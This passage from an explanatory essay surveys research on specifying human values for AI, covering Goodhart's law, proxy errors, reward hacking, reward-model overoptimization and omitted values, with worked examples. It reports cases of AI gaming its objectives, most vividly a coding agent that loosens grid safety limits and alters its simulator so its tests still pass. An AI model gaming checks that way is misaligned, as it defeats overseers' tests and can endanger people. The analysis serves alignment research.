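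Someone who believes in a robust definition can accept all of this and say that the definition should describe the whole set of admissible functions. Wentworth made a similar point about trees, saying that an exact account of someone's values should leave unclear questions unclear. This is the best reply to the argument from vagueness, since a vague concept can have a precise description. But the edges of the set are also unclear. Suppose Hana must choose between the two extremes and (38, 38), and the AI picks the option with the highest lowest score across the set. If 0.4 is the lowest admissible weight for either good, each extreme has a lowest score of 40, and the AI picks an extreme. If 0.35 is also admissible, that score falls to 35 and the AI picks (38, 38). It is hard to believe that Hana's values determine whether 0.35 is admissible. With more extreme options, even a small error about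 the edge of the set could matter.

### What pluralists would build instead

Chang thinks current AI makes two mistakes about values. In a 2021 New Statesman column, she wrote that it treats values as quantities like length or weight, although the joy of holding a newborn and the pleasure of playing with a puppy don't belong on one scale. It also treats two options as equally good whenever neither is better, so a coin toss could decide between them. Chang has proposed building machines that recognize hard choices and bring in a person, who can then commit to one of the options.

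In *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, Wang (2025) argues that many existing AI agents that pursue several objectives are structurally unable to identify incommensurable options. These agents look for options that no alternative beats on every objective, but that test isn't enough to identify a hard choice. Neither (50, 1) nor (1, 2) beats the other on both goods, yet this isn't a hard choice for Hana, since both of her functions strongly favor (50, 1). Wang also argues that asking a human isn't a sufficient solution in many settings where agents make decisions.

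Developers can also leave vague words as they are. The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 uses words such as "good" and "ethical" in their ordinary sense and leaves open whether that sense is determinate. This practical choice lets a model draw on everything people have written about ethics, and it works best in the ordinary cases where people agree on how to use the words.

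In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want to replace the goal of satisfying preferences altogether. They suggest modeling a human decision in three stages. A person first evaluates the options by separate standards, such as beauty or helpfulness, then weighs these evaluations against one another where possible, and finally acts on a ranking that may be incomplete. People will often weigh standards against one another within a narrow task, such as choosing a route to work, even if they would refuse to do so for their lives as a whole. The paper concludes that an AI system should follow standards suited to its role, as a good assistant does, and that the people it affects should negotiate those standards.

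They also propose a use for gaps in an AI's preferences. Suppose an assistant earns one point for summarizing an email and a fifth of a point for attempting a difficult proof. If it tries to maximize its total, it has a reason to persuade its user to ask for summaries. They would instead have the assistant rank the ways of carrying out any given series of tasks, but have no preference between one series and another. It would then try to do each task well without trying to influence which tasks it gets. They acknowledge that nobody knows how to build this into systems at scale.

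In *Societal and technological progress*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) reject the assumption that people would come to agree under ideal conditions. They call it the Axiom of Rational Convergence and find it in much writing on AI alignment, including Yudkowsky's proposal for coherent extrapolated volition. They compare it to Euclid's axiom about parallel lines, which mathematicians can replace to get a different but consistent geometry. Their own theory treats disagreement as permanent. Following the philosopher Richard Rorty, they compare moral progress to sewing a large, colorful quilt rather than to getting a clearer view of something true and deep.

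They emphasize the conventions and institutions that let people live together without shared values. Opposing legislators can pass laws because they follow the same procedures, and someone who loses in court may accept the ruling because they consider the process legitimate. So they want AI systems to behave appropriately for their setting. A mildly offensive joke may be fine from an assistant that helps comedians write but unacceptable from one that provides technical support. They recommend giving AI systems much more information about their surroundings, letting communities customize the systems they use, updating the systems continually through feedback, and dividing authority over them among many overlapping bodies.

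Leibo and colleagues' evidence against convergence is that some disagreements persist even when people have more education, information and time. This counts against convergence, but it can't settle what people would conclude with unlimited time and information, because nobody has observed people in that position. The comparison with geometry doesn't help either, since choosing an axiom doesn't determine whether real people would agree, which Leibo and colleagues say should be studied empirically. They also decline to assume convergence about facts, because standards of evidence vary between cultures. Pluralism about values doesn't depend on disagreement about facts. Hana and a friend could agree on every fact about two countries and still weigh freedom and security differently.

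Yudkowsky's proposal depends less on convergence than this criticism suggests, because his AI was supposed to act only where people's extrapolated wishes agreed. If they agreed on almost nothing, though, it would have very little to do. The quilt also needs some agreement. Leibo and colleagues would let communities customize their AI systems only within broader social limits, and they accept that peaceful coexistence often relies on widely shared norms, such as the condemnation of war crimes. They regard these norms as practical tools that people made, not as timeless truths. Their plan also requires that no person, group or AI system become powerful enough to dominate the others, so it offers little guidance on what a dominant system should try to achieve.

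## Whether a close approximation must fail when it is maximized

Suppose the designers of a very powerful AI define human values as well as they can and have the AI maximize that definition. The definition will certainly be wrong somewhere. How much harm this does depends on the kind of error, although many people take Goodhart's law to mean that even a tiny error would ruin everything. A definition can be slightly wrong about every outcome, or right about nearly every outcome and disastrously wrong about a few. To study the difference, researchers usually assume that every outcome has a true value, which pluralists would deny, and ask how much of that value the AI would lose.

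### Errors that are small everywhere

John Wentworth has pointed out that a proxy can't fail badly if it is close to true value everywhere. Write u(x) for the true value of an outcome x and û(x) for the proxy's score, and suppose that they never differ by more than ε:

|û(x) − u(x)| ≤ ε for every x

Let b be the outcome that is really best and c the one with the highest score. The true value of c is at least its score minus ε. Its score is at least as high as b's, and b's score is at least b's true value minus ε. Therefore

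u(c) ≥ û(c) − ε ≥ û(b) − ε ≥ u(b) − 2ε

If the proxy is never off by more than ε, an AI that maximizes it loses at most 2ε of true value compared with the best outcome. With a maximum error of 0.05, the loss is at most 0.10. The loss can reach 0.10 if the best outcome has a true value of 0.90 and another has 0.80, but the proxy scores both at 0.85 and the AI picks the second.

This limit doesn't depend on the number of outcomes, so a wider search can't increase the loss beyond it. The limit also applies to gambles, because an average of errors no larger than ε is no larger than ε.

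Wentworth concludes that Goodhart's law is a problem of generalization, not approximation. In the familiar examples, a measure is accurate in one region but not even roughly accurate outside it. The Soviet planners' nail count, for instance, was roughly right for ordinary factories but far off for one that made only tiny nails.

Under this guarantee, not every imperfection is fatal, but a 'small' loss may still matter a great deal. If 0 is the worst future anyone could create and 1 is the best, a loss of 0.10 might include most of what people now care about. A commenter also warned that some quantities can't be computed even approximately, and suspected that a powerful AI's value function would be one of them. Wentworth answered a similar worry about mutual information by noting that programmers routinely write software that avoids infinite loops, even though Turing proved that no algorithm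 can decide for every program whether it halts.

### Errors that are rare

Designers can't check a definition against every outcome, but they could test it on a sample to check that it is nearly always right. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) ask whether a definition that passes such a test would be safe to maximize.

In their model, people assign each state of the world x a value f(x), and the AI has its own value function g(x). An optimizer is a rule that takes g, a starting distribution over states and an amount of power k, and produces a new distribution. With zero power, the distribution stays the same. More power never lowers the expected value of g, and as k grows without limit, nearly all the probability moves to states where g is close to its maximum. For example, the Boltzmann optimizer gives each state a probability proportional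 to

p(x) e^(k g(x))

where p is the starting distribution. Cross and colleagues call g a catastrophic proxy if, for every optimizer and every starting distribution, the expected value of f falls to its lowest possible level as k grows.

They illustrate this with an AI that controls two switches at a railway junction as two trains approach. People want both trains to go straight, mind somewhat if one has to turn, and above all don't want both to turn, because then they will crash.

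| Setting | True value | Proxy's score |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

If all four settings start out equally likely, the expected true value is 0.5. With the Boltzmann optimizer at k = 10, a crash is 70% likely and the expected true value is 0.26. At k = 50, a crash is more than 99% likely.

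This proxy is wrong about a quarter of the settings, so even a lenient test might reject it. But a junction with 20 switches has 1,048,576 settings, and a proxy could be right about all of them except the worst and still be catastrophic. Cross and colleagues prove this in general for a finite world in which values run from 0 to 1, the states aren't all equally good and none is perfect. If |X| is the number of states and the test allows g to differ from f on a fraction β of them, a catastrophic proxy can pass exactly when

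β ≥ 1/|X|

The proof raises the worst state's score to 1 and leaves the other scores unchanged. Only a test that allows no errors would rule this out.

The result is less bleak if people regard some states as perfect. An optimizer could then choose one of those states, so a proxy is catastrophic only if it also marks down every perfect state. When f takes at least three different values, the smallest β that allows a catastrophic proxy is the number of perfect states plus one, divided by |X|. If 100 out of 1,000 states are perfect, a catastrophic proxy must be wrong about at least 101 states. However, a proxy with fewer errors isn't necessarily safe. If it gives the worst state a score of 1 and scores the perfect states correctly, the outcome depends on how the optimizer breaks the tie.

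Cross and colleagues also consider a continuous world, in which each state is a list of n numbers between 0 and 1. Value functions have no sudden jumps, and each reaches both 0 and 1 somewhere. A proxy passes the test if the probability that its error on a random state is larger than α is less than β. For every value function f, some catastrophic proxy passes, however small α and β are.

The proof adds a thin spike at the worst state. Suppose the world is a line from 0 to 1 and f(x) = x, so the worst state is at 0 and the best is at 1. Let g drop from 1 at x = 0 to 0 at x = 0.001, then climb in a straight line to 0.99 at x = 1. Outside the first thousandth of the line, g is within 0.01 of f. Researchers who checked 100 random points would miss the spike about nine times out of ten, and a thinner spike would be even harder to find.

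Maximizing this proxy works well at first. Starting from a uniform distribution, the Boltzmann optimizer raises the expected true value from 0.5 to about 0.99 at k = 100, because the broad slope on the right contains far more good states than the spike contains bad ones. At k = 1,000, the spike's slightly greater height outweighs the slope's greater width, and the expected true value falls to about 0.04. Someone who saw only the results up to k = 100 would have no reason to expect this drop.

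Assuming that neither function changes abruptly makes spikes easier to detect on a line, but it helps far less when many numbers describe each state. On a line, if neither function changes by more than 5 units per unit of distance, an error of 1 anywhere means that errors exceed 0.05 across at least 9% of the line, and a modest sample would find them. If 100 numbers describe each state, the same assumption allows a region of large errors that covers less than one part in 10⁷⁰ of the possible states. Researchers could deliberately sample the worst states only if they knew where those states were.

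None of this shows that training an AI would produce such a proxy. Cross and colleagues emphasize that they have proved only that catastrophic proxies exist, and they describe the spike as "not particularly natural". They expect most natural proxies that pass a strict test to be well aligned. To estimate the danger, someone would have to estimate how likely training is to produce each possible proxy. Assuming that simpler proxies are more likely would be reasonable, but the probability of any particular proxy would then depend heavily on the programming language used to measure its simplicity.

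### How much information a safe proxy needs

An error can do serious harm even if it doesn't overrate the very worst state. If nearly all possible arrangements of matter are worthless to people, a random error will usually make a worthless one look wonderful. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) argues from a similar idea that maximizing a fixed proxy normally fails, at least under certain assumptions.

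One paper contrasts an AI that acts at random with one that competently maximizes an arbitrary goal. A humanoid robot that moves its joints at random will just fall over. A superintelligent robot with a randomly chosen goal would remake the world into whatever scored highest, which would probably be terrible for people. In the paper's model, the danger therefore comes from competence. In one example, a coding agent runs an electricity grid and is scored on reducing outages and passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that its code still passes. Engineers could forbid this trick, but they couldn't list every such trick in advance.

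The main theorem gives the least information that a proxy must contain about true value, in bits, if maximizing it is to achieve an average value of at least s:

bits ≥ (1/p) × [s log₂(s/q) + (1 − s) log₂((1 − s)/(1 − q))]

Here q is the average true value from maximizing the best goal chosen in complete ignorance, plus half a standard deviation, and p is the greatest chance that a capable agent could bring about any one specific outcome if it tried. If s is 0.5 and q is 0.001, the part in square brackets is about 4 bits. If p is one in a billion, the proxy must then contain about 4 billion bits. A person's answer about which of two outcomes is better supplies at most one bit, so designers would need at least 4 billion answers.

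The theorem assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. Human values don't fit this assumption, since anyone who learns that people hated one famine can guess how they would feel about the next. Marklund and colleagues therefore also consider a case where outcomes in the same group have the same value, and argue that the requirement could still be enormous. But learning about one group still reveals nothing about the others, so the theorem has little bearing on a system that has learned general facts about what people care about.

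More encouragingly, they also prove that however little information a proxy is allowed to contain, some proxy improves on ignorance if the agent pursues it only weakly.

### Thin-tailed and heavy-tailed errors

Another approach is to treat the errors as random and ask how often large ones occur. Suppose that true value V follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that the proxy is

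U = V + X

where X is an error unrelated to V. If X follows the same bell curve, this is Garrabrant's regressional kind of Goodhart's law, in which true value keeps rising at half the rate of the score. High scores usually combine a fairly high value with a fairly large error, because one enormous error is far less likely.

Now suppose that the error is greater than x with probability 1/x², for any x above 1. The probability of an error above 20 is 1 in 400, while the probability of a true value above 10 is about 1 in 10²³. Extremely high scores therefore come almost entirely from error. The average true value is about 0.5 for options that score above 5, 0.1 for those above 20, and 0.01 for those above 200.

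The difference lies in the tail, meaning how quickly the probability of an extreme error falls. An error is heavy-tailed if this probability falls more slowly than any exponential curve:

e^(tx) P(X > x) → ∞ for every t > 0

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove general versions of both results for errors unrelated to true value. If true value has no upper limit and the error's tail is thin enough, selecting for ever higher scores raises the expected true value without limit. If the error is heavy-tailed and the tail of true value is sufficiently thinner, the expected true value returns to the average. They call this "catastrophic Goodhart", although it is milder than the catastrophe Cross and colleagues describe, in which true value falls to its minimum.

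They also examine a common safeguard. Developers often train a language model with a reward model, a second model that predicts which answers people would prefer. To stop the language model from exploiting the reward model's errors, they penalize it for moving too far from its original behavior. They measure this distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL = Σ P(x) ln [P(x)/Q(x)]

where Q gives the original probability of each output and P the new one. With a heavy-tailed error, a model can get an enormous average score at almost no KL cost by producing absurdly overrated outputs very rarely. Suppose the original model's score exceeds x with probability 1/x². If a new model scores above 1,000 on 1% of occasions and otherwise behaves as before, its average score rises by about 20, but its KL divergence is only about 0.08. By using outputs that score above a million once in 100,000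 occasions, it could get the same increase for a KL divergence of about 0.00015. Its outputs would be almost the same as before, so its true value needn't have improved at all.

Kwa and colleagues then looked for heavy tails in two real reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. They scored 30,000 sequences of random text fragments and 16,000 sequences written by a chat model, and searched for sequences with unusually high scores. Most of the results suggested thin tails. But they couldn't examine all of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, so they don't rule out extreme scores among the rest.

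Thin-tailed errors don't guarantee that more selection keeps raising true value if the errors are related to it. In one example, ordinary options, with true values between −1 and 1, have bell-curve errors that average zero, and all other options have no error. An extremely high score then almost certainly belongs to an overrated ordinary option, so no amount of selection raises the expected true value above 1.

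In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which further optimization is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) add a benign form, in which the proxy gradually stops distinguishing among the best options but true value keeps rising. They find that when the proxy's errors follow a bell curve, the benign form holds even if the errors are related to true value, as long as true value varies more than the errors do.

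They also give an example of the strong form. True value is never negative and averages 1, and the worst options tend to have the largest errors. Among options that score above 100, true value averages about one ten-thousandth with one heavy-tailed error distribution, but only about one hundred-millionth with another whose tail is thinner. A thinner tail was safer when the error was unrelated to true value, but here it is worse because only an option with almost no true value is likely to have a large error. Designers therefore need to know which options have large errors as well as how large the errors can be.

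Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that nobody can know whether a proxy will fail when it is maximized, because nobody can write down the true goal and compare the proxy with it. They conclude that the strong form of Goodhart's law is a plausible default for general-purpose AI and that developers should limit optimization in advance. Not knowing the proxy's errors is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't make the strong form more likely than the benign one.

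Designers could try to remove heavy tails by setting a maximum and minimum score. Kwa and colleagues warn that this can introduce a new error. Financial returns, for example, are heavy-tailed, and a trading program with a limited score would treat a very large loss and a ruinous one alike. If a few possible futures really are vastly better or worse than the rest, a limited score would not show the AI how large the difference is.

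### Proxies that never rank two options wrongly

One could also ask for a proxy that gets every comparison right, even if its scores are wrong. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy hackable if it scores any policy, or way of behaving, higher than one that is really better. Otherwise the proxy is unhackable, and no improvement in its score can make things worse.

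In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point. A proxy that gives 1 point each for the attic and bedroom but nothing for the kitchen is unhackable. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms. Small changes in the true values can also matter. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are worth 1, 1.5 and 2 points respectively, a proxy that counts them equally never reverses a comparison. If the kitchen is worth 3, the same proxy scores the attic and bedroom together above the kitchen alone, although they are worth only 2.5.

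These examples assume that the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. If it can also act at random, even the proxy that ignores only the kitchen becomes hackable. Cleaning the bedroom half the time has a proxy score and a true value of 0.5, while always cleaning the kitchen has a proxy score of 0 and a true value of 1.

Skalse and colleagues prove that nearly every proxy is hackable, meaning that it ranks some two policies in the opposite order to the true reward. Suppose that a proxy is unhackable, and that neither it nor the true reward treats all policies as equally good. The two must then share a best policy and a worst one. Suppose also that an AI can follow the best policy with probability λ and the worst one otherwise. Any other policy has the same true value as this mixture at some λ, and the same proxy score at some λ. If these were 0.6 and 0.4, the mixture at 0.5 would be worse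 than the policy in true value but better according to the proxy, which contradicts the assumption. The two values of λ must therefore be equal for every policy, so the proxy and the true reward rank all policies identically. A longer proof covers AIs that can't choose a policy at random at the start and then stick to it. The result also holds among policies that are close to the best. But if there are only finitely many policies to choose from, as in the original cleaning example, useful unhackable proxies always exist.

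A proxy that is within 0.001 of true value everywhere will usually be hackable, because it can reverse the order of two options that are almost equally good. But by Wentworth's argument, an AI that maximizes this proxy loses at most 0.002 of true value. Unhackability is therefore a much stricter standard than safety requires, and Skalse and colleagues themselves say that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". They cite experiments by Pan and colleagues in which optimizing flawed proxies led to reward hacking in five of nine settings.

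*Correlated Proxies* (2024) takes a less demanding approach. It starts from a proxy that is correlated with the true reward when the AI behaves as some existing policy would. According to *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), such a proxy counts as hackable only if maximizing it gives a worse result than the existing policy does. This definition therefore ignores harmless reversals.

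### Measurements on learned reward models

Researchers can measure how soon optimization becomes harmful if they have something to treat as the truth. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model, for this purpose. The gold model compared 100,000 pairs of answers. They then trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons to serve as proxies.

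They optimized a language model's answers in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n answers and the proxy picks one. In reinforcement learning, the model itself changes to get higher scores from the proxy. In both cases, the gold model's score first rose and then fell while the proxy's score continued to rise. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, the gain in the gold score closely followed

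best-of-n: d(α − βd)
reinforcement learning: d(α − β ln d)

where α and β are constants that depend on the proxy. By the first formula, the gold score peaks at d = α/2β, and all the improvement is gone by the time d has doubled. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

Larger proxies and more comparisons led to higher gold scores and less over-optimization, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than guessing. A larger language model didn't over-optimize more than a smaller one. Penalizing KL divergence had much the same effect as stopping training early.

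If the proxy's errors had been bell-curve noise unrelated to true value, the gold score would have kept rising, but it fell. Kwa and colleagues think the errors were probably related to true value, with the answers that the proxy overrated most tending to have features that the gold model scored low. The decline also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train a language model directly on comparisons, with GPT-4's judgments used as the measure of true value.

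These experiments used models from the GPT-3 era. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias repeated them on a larger scale in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), focusing on how much a proxy improves with more data. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, and their proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, then had them choose among up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new questions. For each proxy, they recorded the highest gold score it reached at any number of answers.

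This peak rose very slowly with M, the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 57.1% for a straight line. The pattern was similar when added noise changed about a third of the gold model's answers. A curve based on log M fitted the smallest proxy almost as well without noise and slightly better with it, so the exact formula is less certain than the slow growth.

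Aouad and colleagues derive the square root from a simple model in which true scores follow a bell curve and the achievable gain is roughly proportional to

√min(log M, K)

where K is the KL divergence that the developers allow. In this model, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 increases the gain by about 40%. Doubling it again would require about 8 × 10²¹ comparisons. Part of the difficulty has nothing to do with errors, since even a perfect judge finds it harder and harder to improve on the best answer so far. The formula also indicates how hard to optimize. If K is much larger than log M, the AI is searching further than the data can guide it.

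In all these experiments, the "true" score came from another model. This made exact measurement possible, but the experiments couldn't show how closely either model matched what people want. Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human preferences to future work. A gold model also gives every answer a definite score, without the vagueness or inconsistency that people show when asked what they value. The failures in these experiments were also only bad answers to questions, which are much less serious than a bad future.

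### Which kind of closeness designers could establish

A proxy would be safe if it were close to true value for every outcome, but nobody can establish that by sampling. Designers would need a proof, which requires an exact definition of true value. Paul Christiano's formal proposal could supply one in principle, because it defines an exact utility function, though no computer could calculate it. Someone might then prove that a simpler function stays within ε of Christiano's for every outcome, but nobody has shown how. Even with such a proof, people would still have to decide whether Christiano's function describes their values.

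If several different utility functions are equally acceptable accounts of someone's values, one proxy can't be close to all of them everywhere. Hana's two weightings gave scores 20 points apart to a country with 100 units of freedom and no security, so any single score for that country is wrong by at least 10 points according to one of them. The gap grows as countries become more lopsided, so Wentworth's guarantee is of little use unless the AI stays among fairly balanced ones.

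Designers can measure closeness on average, at least for situations that people understand well enough to judge. This provides a guarantee only if the AI doesn't optimize too hard. One design that Cross and colleagues recommend exploring is the quantilizer, which picks at random from the highest-scoring options instead of taking the very highest. Suppose that the proxy's average error across ordinary options is δ, and that the AI picks at random from the best-scoring fraction q of them. This makes any option at most 1/q times as likely as before, so the average error among the AI's choices is at most

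δ/q

If the average error is 0.001 and the AI picks at random from the top 1% of options, the limit is 0.1. At the junction with 20 switches, an AI that took the highest-scoring setting would cause the crash, while one that picked at random from the top 1% would cause it about once in 10,000 choices. The random choice would also usually miss the best setting. The limit holds only if designers sampled the kinds of options the AI will face, which they can't do for a future unlike anything people have judged.

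## What happens when a definition omits or misweights something people value

A definition of human values might omit something that matters, or include everything but give some things too much or too little weight. In 2009, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that a single omission could ruin the future. He called human value "fragile" because it has many parts, and losing certain ones would make the rest nearly worthless. He didn't claim this about every part.

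Yudkowsky's best-known example is boredom. An AI might learn almost everything people value but miss that they dislike repetition. It could then find the best possible experience and repeat it forever. He also imagined a future whose inhabitants feel that they have made discoveries and fallen in love when they haven't, and another with real discoveries but nobody conscious to enjoy them.

A single omission can do a lot of damage. Suppose the best possible day is worth 10 and an ordinary good day is worth 6, but each time a day is repeated it is worth half as much as the time before. A thousand different good days are worth 6,000, while living the best day a thousand times is worth about 20. An AI whose definition leaves out the penalty for repetition will value the thousand repeated days at 10,000 and choose them.

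Yudkowsky argues that an intelligent system need not value novelty as humans do, because trying new things is useful only up to a point. An efficient optimizer explores until further searching isn't worth the effort, then sticks with the best option it has found. Humans want novelty for its own sake, which he regards as a peculiarity of how we evolved.

Not everyone would find the repetitive future worthless. In *An Even Deeper Atheism* (2024), Carlsmith says some of his friends would accept it, given their values. Yudkowsky's three striking examples also don't show that omissions are usually disastrous, since he could choose which values to leave out.

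### Maximizing an incomplete list

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, analyze omissions more generally. In their model, a list of features describes the world, and its true value rises with each of them. Resources are limited, so a state s is possible only if

C(s) ≤ 0

where the cost C also rises with every feature. Each feature has a lowest possible level. An AI maximizes a proxy that rises with some of the features and ignores the others.

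"Consequences of Misaligned AI" (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) proves that if an AI settles on a state that maximizes a proxy counting only some of the features people value, every ignored feature will be at its lowest possible level. If an ignored feature were above its minimum, the AI could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise a feature that the proxy counts. That would raise the proxy's score, so the AI hadn't yet reached the maximum. The AI can therefore destroy something people value without having any aversion to it.

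Their example is a system that recommends content online. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. True value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. Since well-being and diversity are hard to measure, the proxy counts only revenue and engagement.

The best state has 5 of each feature, for a total of 20. Suppose that no feature can fall below 0 and that the system starts with 3 each of revenue and engagement and 6 each of diversity and well-being, for a total of 18. As it shifts resources toward revenue and engagement, the total may rise to 20. But the system will keep going until it has about 7.1 each of revenue and engagement and no diversity or well-being, for a total of 14.1.

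The proof assumes that lowering a feature always frees resources for the others. In practice, the things people value often support one another. A company that cares only about output has a reason to keep its workers healthy, because sick workers produce less. An AI that could replace the workers with machines would not have that reason, so this protection may weaken as AI systems become more capable.

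Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that the theorem also doesn't establish that true value will fall. To show that it will, they add a condition called compactness. For every level of true value u, the states that satisfy the cost limit and are worth at least u must form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, this means that changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worth less than u. Under this condition, they prove that maximizing an incomplete proxy will eventually push true value down to any given level, as long as some ignored feature can fall low enough.

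### When the result is worse than the present

The philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), argues that compactness is both too weak and too strong to explain when proxies fail. In his main example, people care about happiness, x, and beauty, y. True value is x + y, neither feature can fall below zero, and the limit on resources is

2^x + 2^y ≤ 20

Each extra unit of happiness or beauty takes twice as many resources as the one before. The best state has about 3.32 units of each, for a total of 6.64. If the proxy counts only happiness, the AI ends up with about 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty.

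Suppose the world starts with 3 units of each, and the AI gives up beauty only when it has to. The table shows four stages of the process.

| Happiness (the proxy's score) | Beauty | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

At first, some resources are unused, so happiness can rise without loss of beauty. By the end, the AI is giving up two units of beauty for a quarter of a unit of happiness.

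If the world starts with 2 units of each, its true value is 4. The AI again finishes at 4.25, so people end up slightly better off, although they could have had much more. Compactness holds from either starting point, so it is too weak a condition to distinguish the harmful case from the mildly beneficial one. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem guarantees a large loss only if beauty can fall far enough below zero, and here it can't.

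It is too strong because it excludes every measure of value that has a lowest possible level. Neth shows this by replacing x + y with

1 / (1 + e^(−(x + y)))

This function ranks the states in the same order as before but always stays between 0 and 1. Compactness no longer holds, because the cost limit by itself lets the features fall indefinitely without true value dropping below 0. The AI still does exactly what it did before. Starting from 3 units of each, it lowers true value from about 0.998 to 0.986.

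Neth proposes two other conditions:

- **Minimal Balance:** in every state with the highest possible true value, some ignored feature is above its minimum.
- **Actual Balance:** some ignored feature is above its minimum now, and every possible state in which that feature is at its minimum is worse than the present.

If Minimal Balance holds, maximizing the proxy can't produce the best state. If Actual Balance holds, maximizing the proxy will eventually make the world worse than it is now. In the example, Minimal Balance holds wherever the world starts. Actual Balance holds if the world starts with 3 units each of happiness and beauty, but not with 2, because no state without beauty is worth more than 4.25. When the starting amounts are equal, the threshold is about 2.12 units of each.

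Neth measures the damage in two ways. Ideal proxy loss, about 2.40 here, is how much worse the AI's result is than the best possible state. Actual proxy loss is how much worse the AI's result is than the present, so it is 1.75 if the world starts with 3 units of each and −0.25 if it starts with 2.

Minimal Balance doesn't guarantee that either loss is large. Suppose people care about beauty only a tenth as much as happiness, so true value is x + 0.1y. The best state then has about 4.18 units of happiness and 0.86 of beauty, and is worth 4.27. An AI that ignores beauty still achieves 4.25, so the omission reduces true value by about half a percent.

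Neth finds Actual Balance plausible for many real proxies. An academic department that counts publications might do better research overall by publishing more papers that are each slightly less significant, but no number of papers would make up for reducing their significance to the minimum. The condition is also plausible for consciousness or freedom, which people would be very unlikely to give up completely for more of everything else, but less plausible for minor pleasures. A long and careful list might leave out only things people could accept losing completely, in which case Neth's argument would give no reason to expect a world worse than the present one. His results also concern only the long run, so they don't show how soon a proxy will start to do harm.

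### Failure without a unique utility function

Neth's conditions matter for the dispute over whether human values are definite because they require fewer facts about value than compactness does. Compactness depends on the size of the numbers a utility function assigns, so it could fail if that function were replaced with another that gives the same ranking. Minimal Balance requires only that some states be best. Actual Balance requires an ordering of states from better to worse, and Neth notes that the ordering can be incomplete.

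A proxy can therefore fail people even if no single utility function describes what they value. Someone who denies that "human values" refers to anything definite can still say that the Soviet nail factory went wrong because a warehouse of useless nails was worse than what the planners had before. That comparison doesn't require a fact about how much a good nail is worth or how to rank everything else a factory could make. Steiner explained the failure by pointing out that all reasonable models of the planners agree about it, and Neth's conditions allow a similar explanation with only a partial ranking.

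But Actual Balance still requires the present to be better than every possible state without the missing feature, and values may be too vague for even that to be true. Suppose Hana now has 45 units each of freedom and security, and an AI that ignores her security sends her to the country with 100 units of freedom and no security. The move makes her life better on one of her two weightings and worse on the other, so the AI has not definitely made her life worse. Such cases are probably less common when the missing feature is something like consciousness, since a future without it would be worse on most ways of weighing human values.

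The model also takes the list of features as given. If people construct some of their values as they go along, a definition could leave out things that nobody values yet, however thorough its writers are.

### The right list with the wrong weights

Cross and colleagues study proxies that rise with every feature people value but can trade those features off differently than people do. Maximizing any such proxy leads to the efficient frontier, where no feature can rise unless another falls. They prove that if the possible amounts of the features are limited, every point on the frontier can be reached by maximizing some proxy of this kind. A proxy that includes everything people value can therefore still lead to the point on the frontier that is worst for them.

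They give the example of an AI that runs a restaurant and optimizes for both the number of meals served and customers' satisfaction. It can buy expensive ingredients and serve a few excellent meals, or buy cheap ones and serve many bad meals. The owners may want a compromise, but a proxy that rises with both quantities can still be highest when the restaurant serves as many meals as possible and customers are completely dissatisfied.

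Neth's example can show how large the error in the weights has to be. Suppose true value is still x + y, and the proxy gives happiness a weight of 1 and beauty the weight in the first column.

| Proxy's weight on beauty | Happiness | Beauty | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.32 | 3.32 | 6.64 |
| 0.5 | 3.74 | 2.74 | 6.47 |
| 0.1 | 4.18 | 0.86 | 5.05 |
| 0.05 | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

If the proxy gives beauty half the correct weight, people lose less than 3% of the best possible value. But if the weight is 1/19 or less, the AI eliminates beauty, just as it would if the proxy omitted it.

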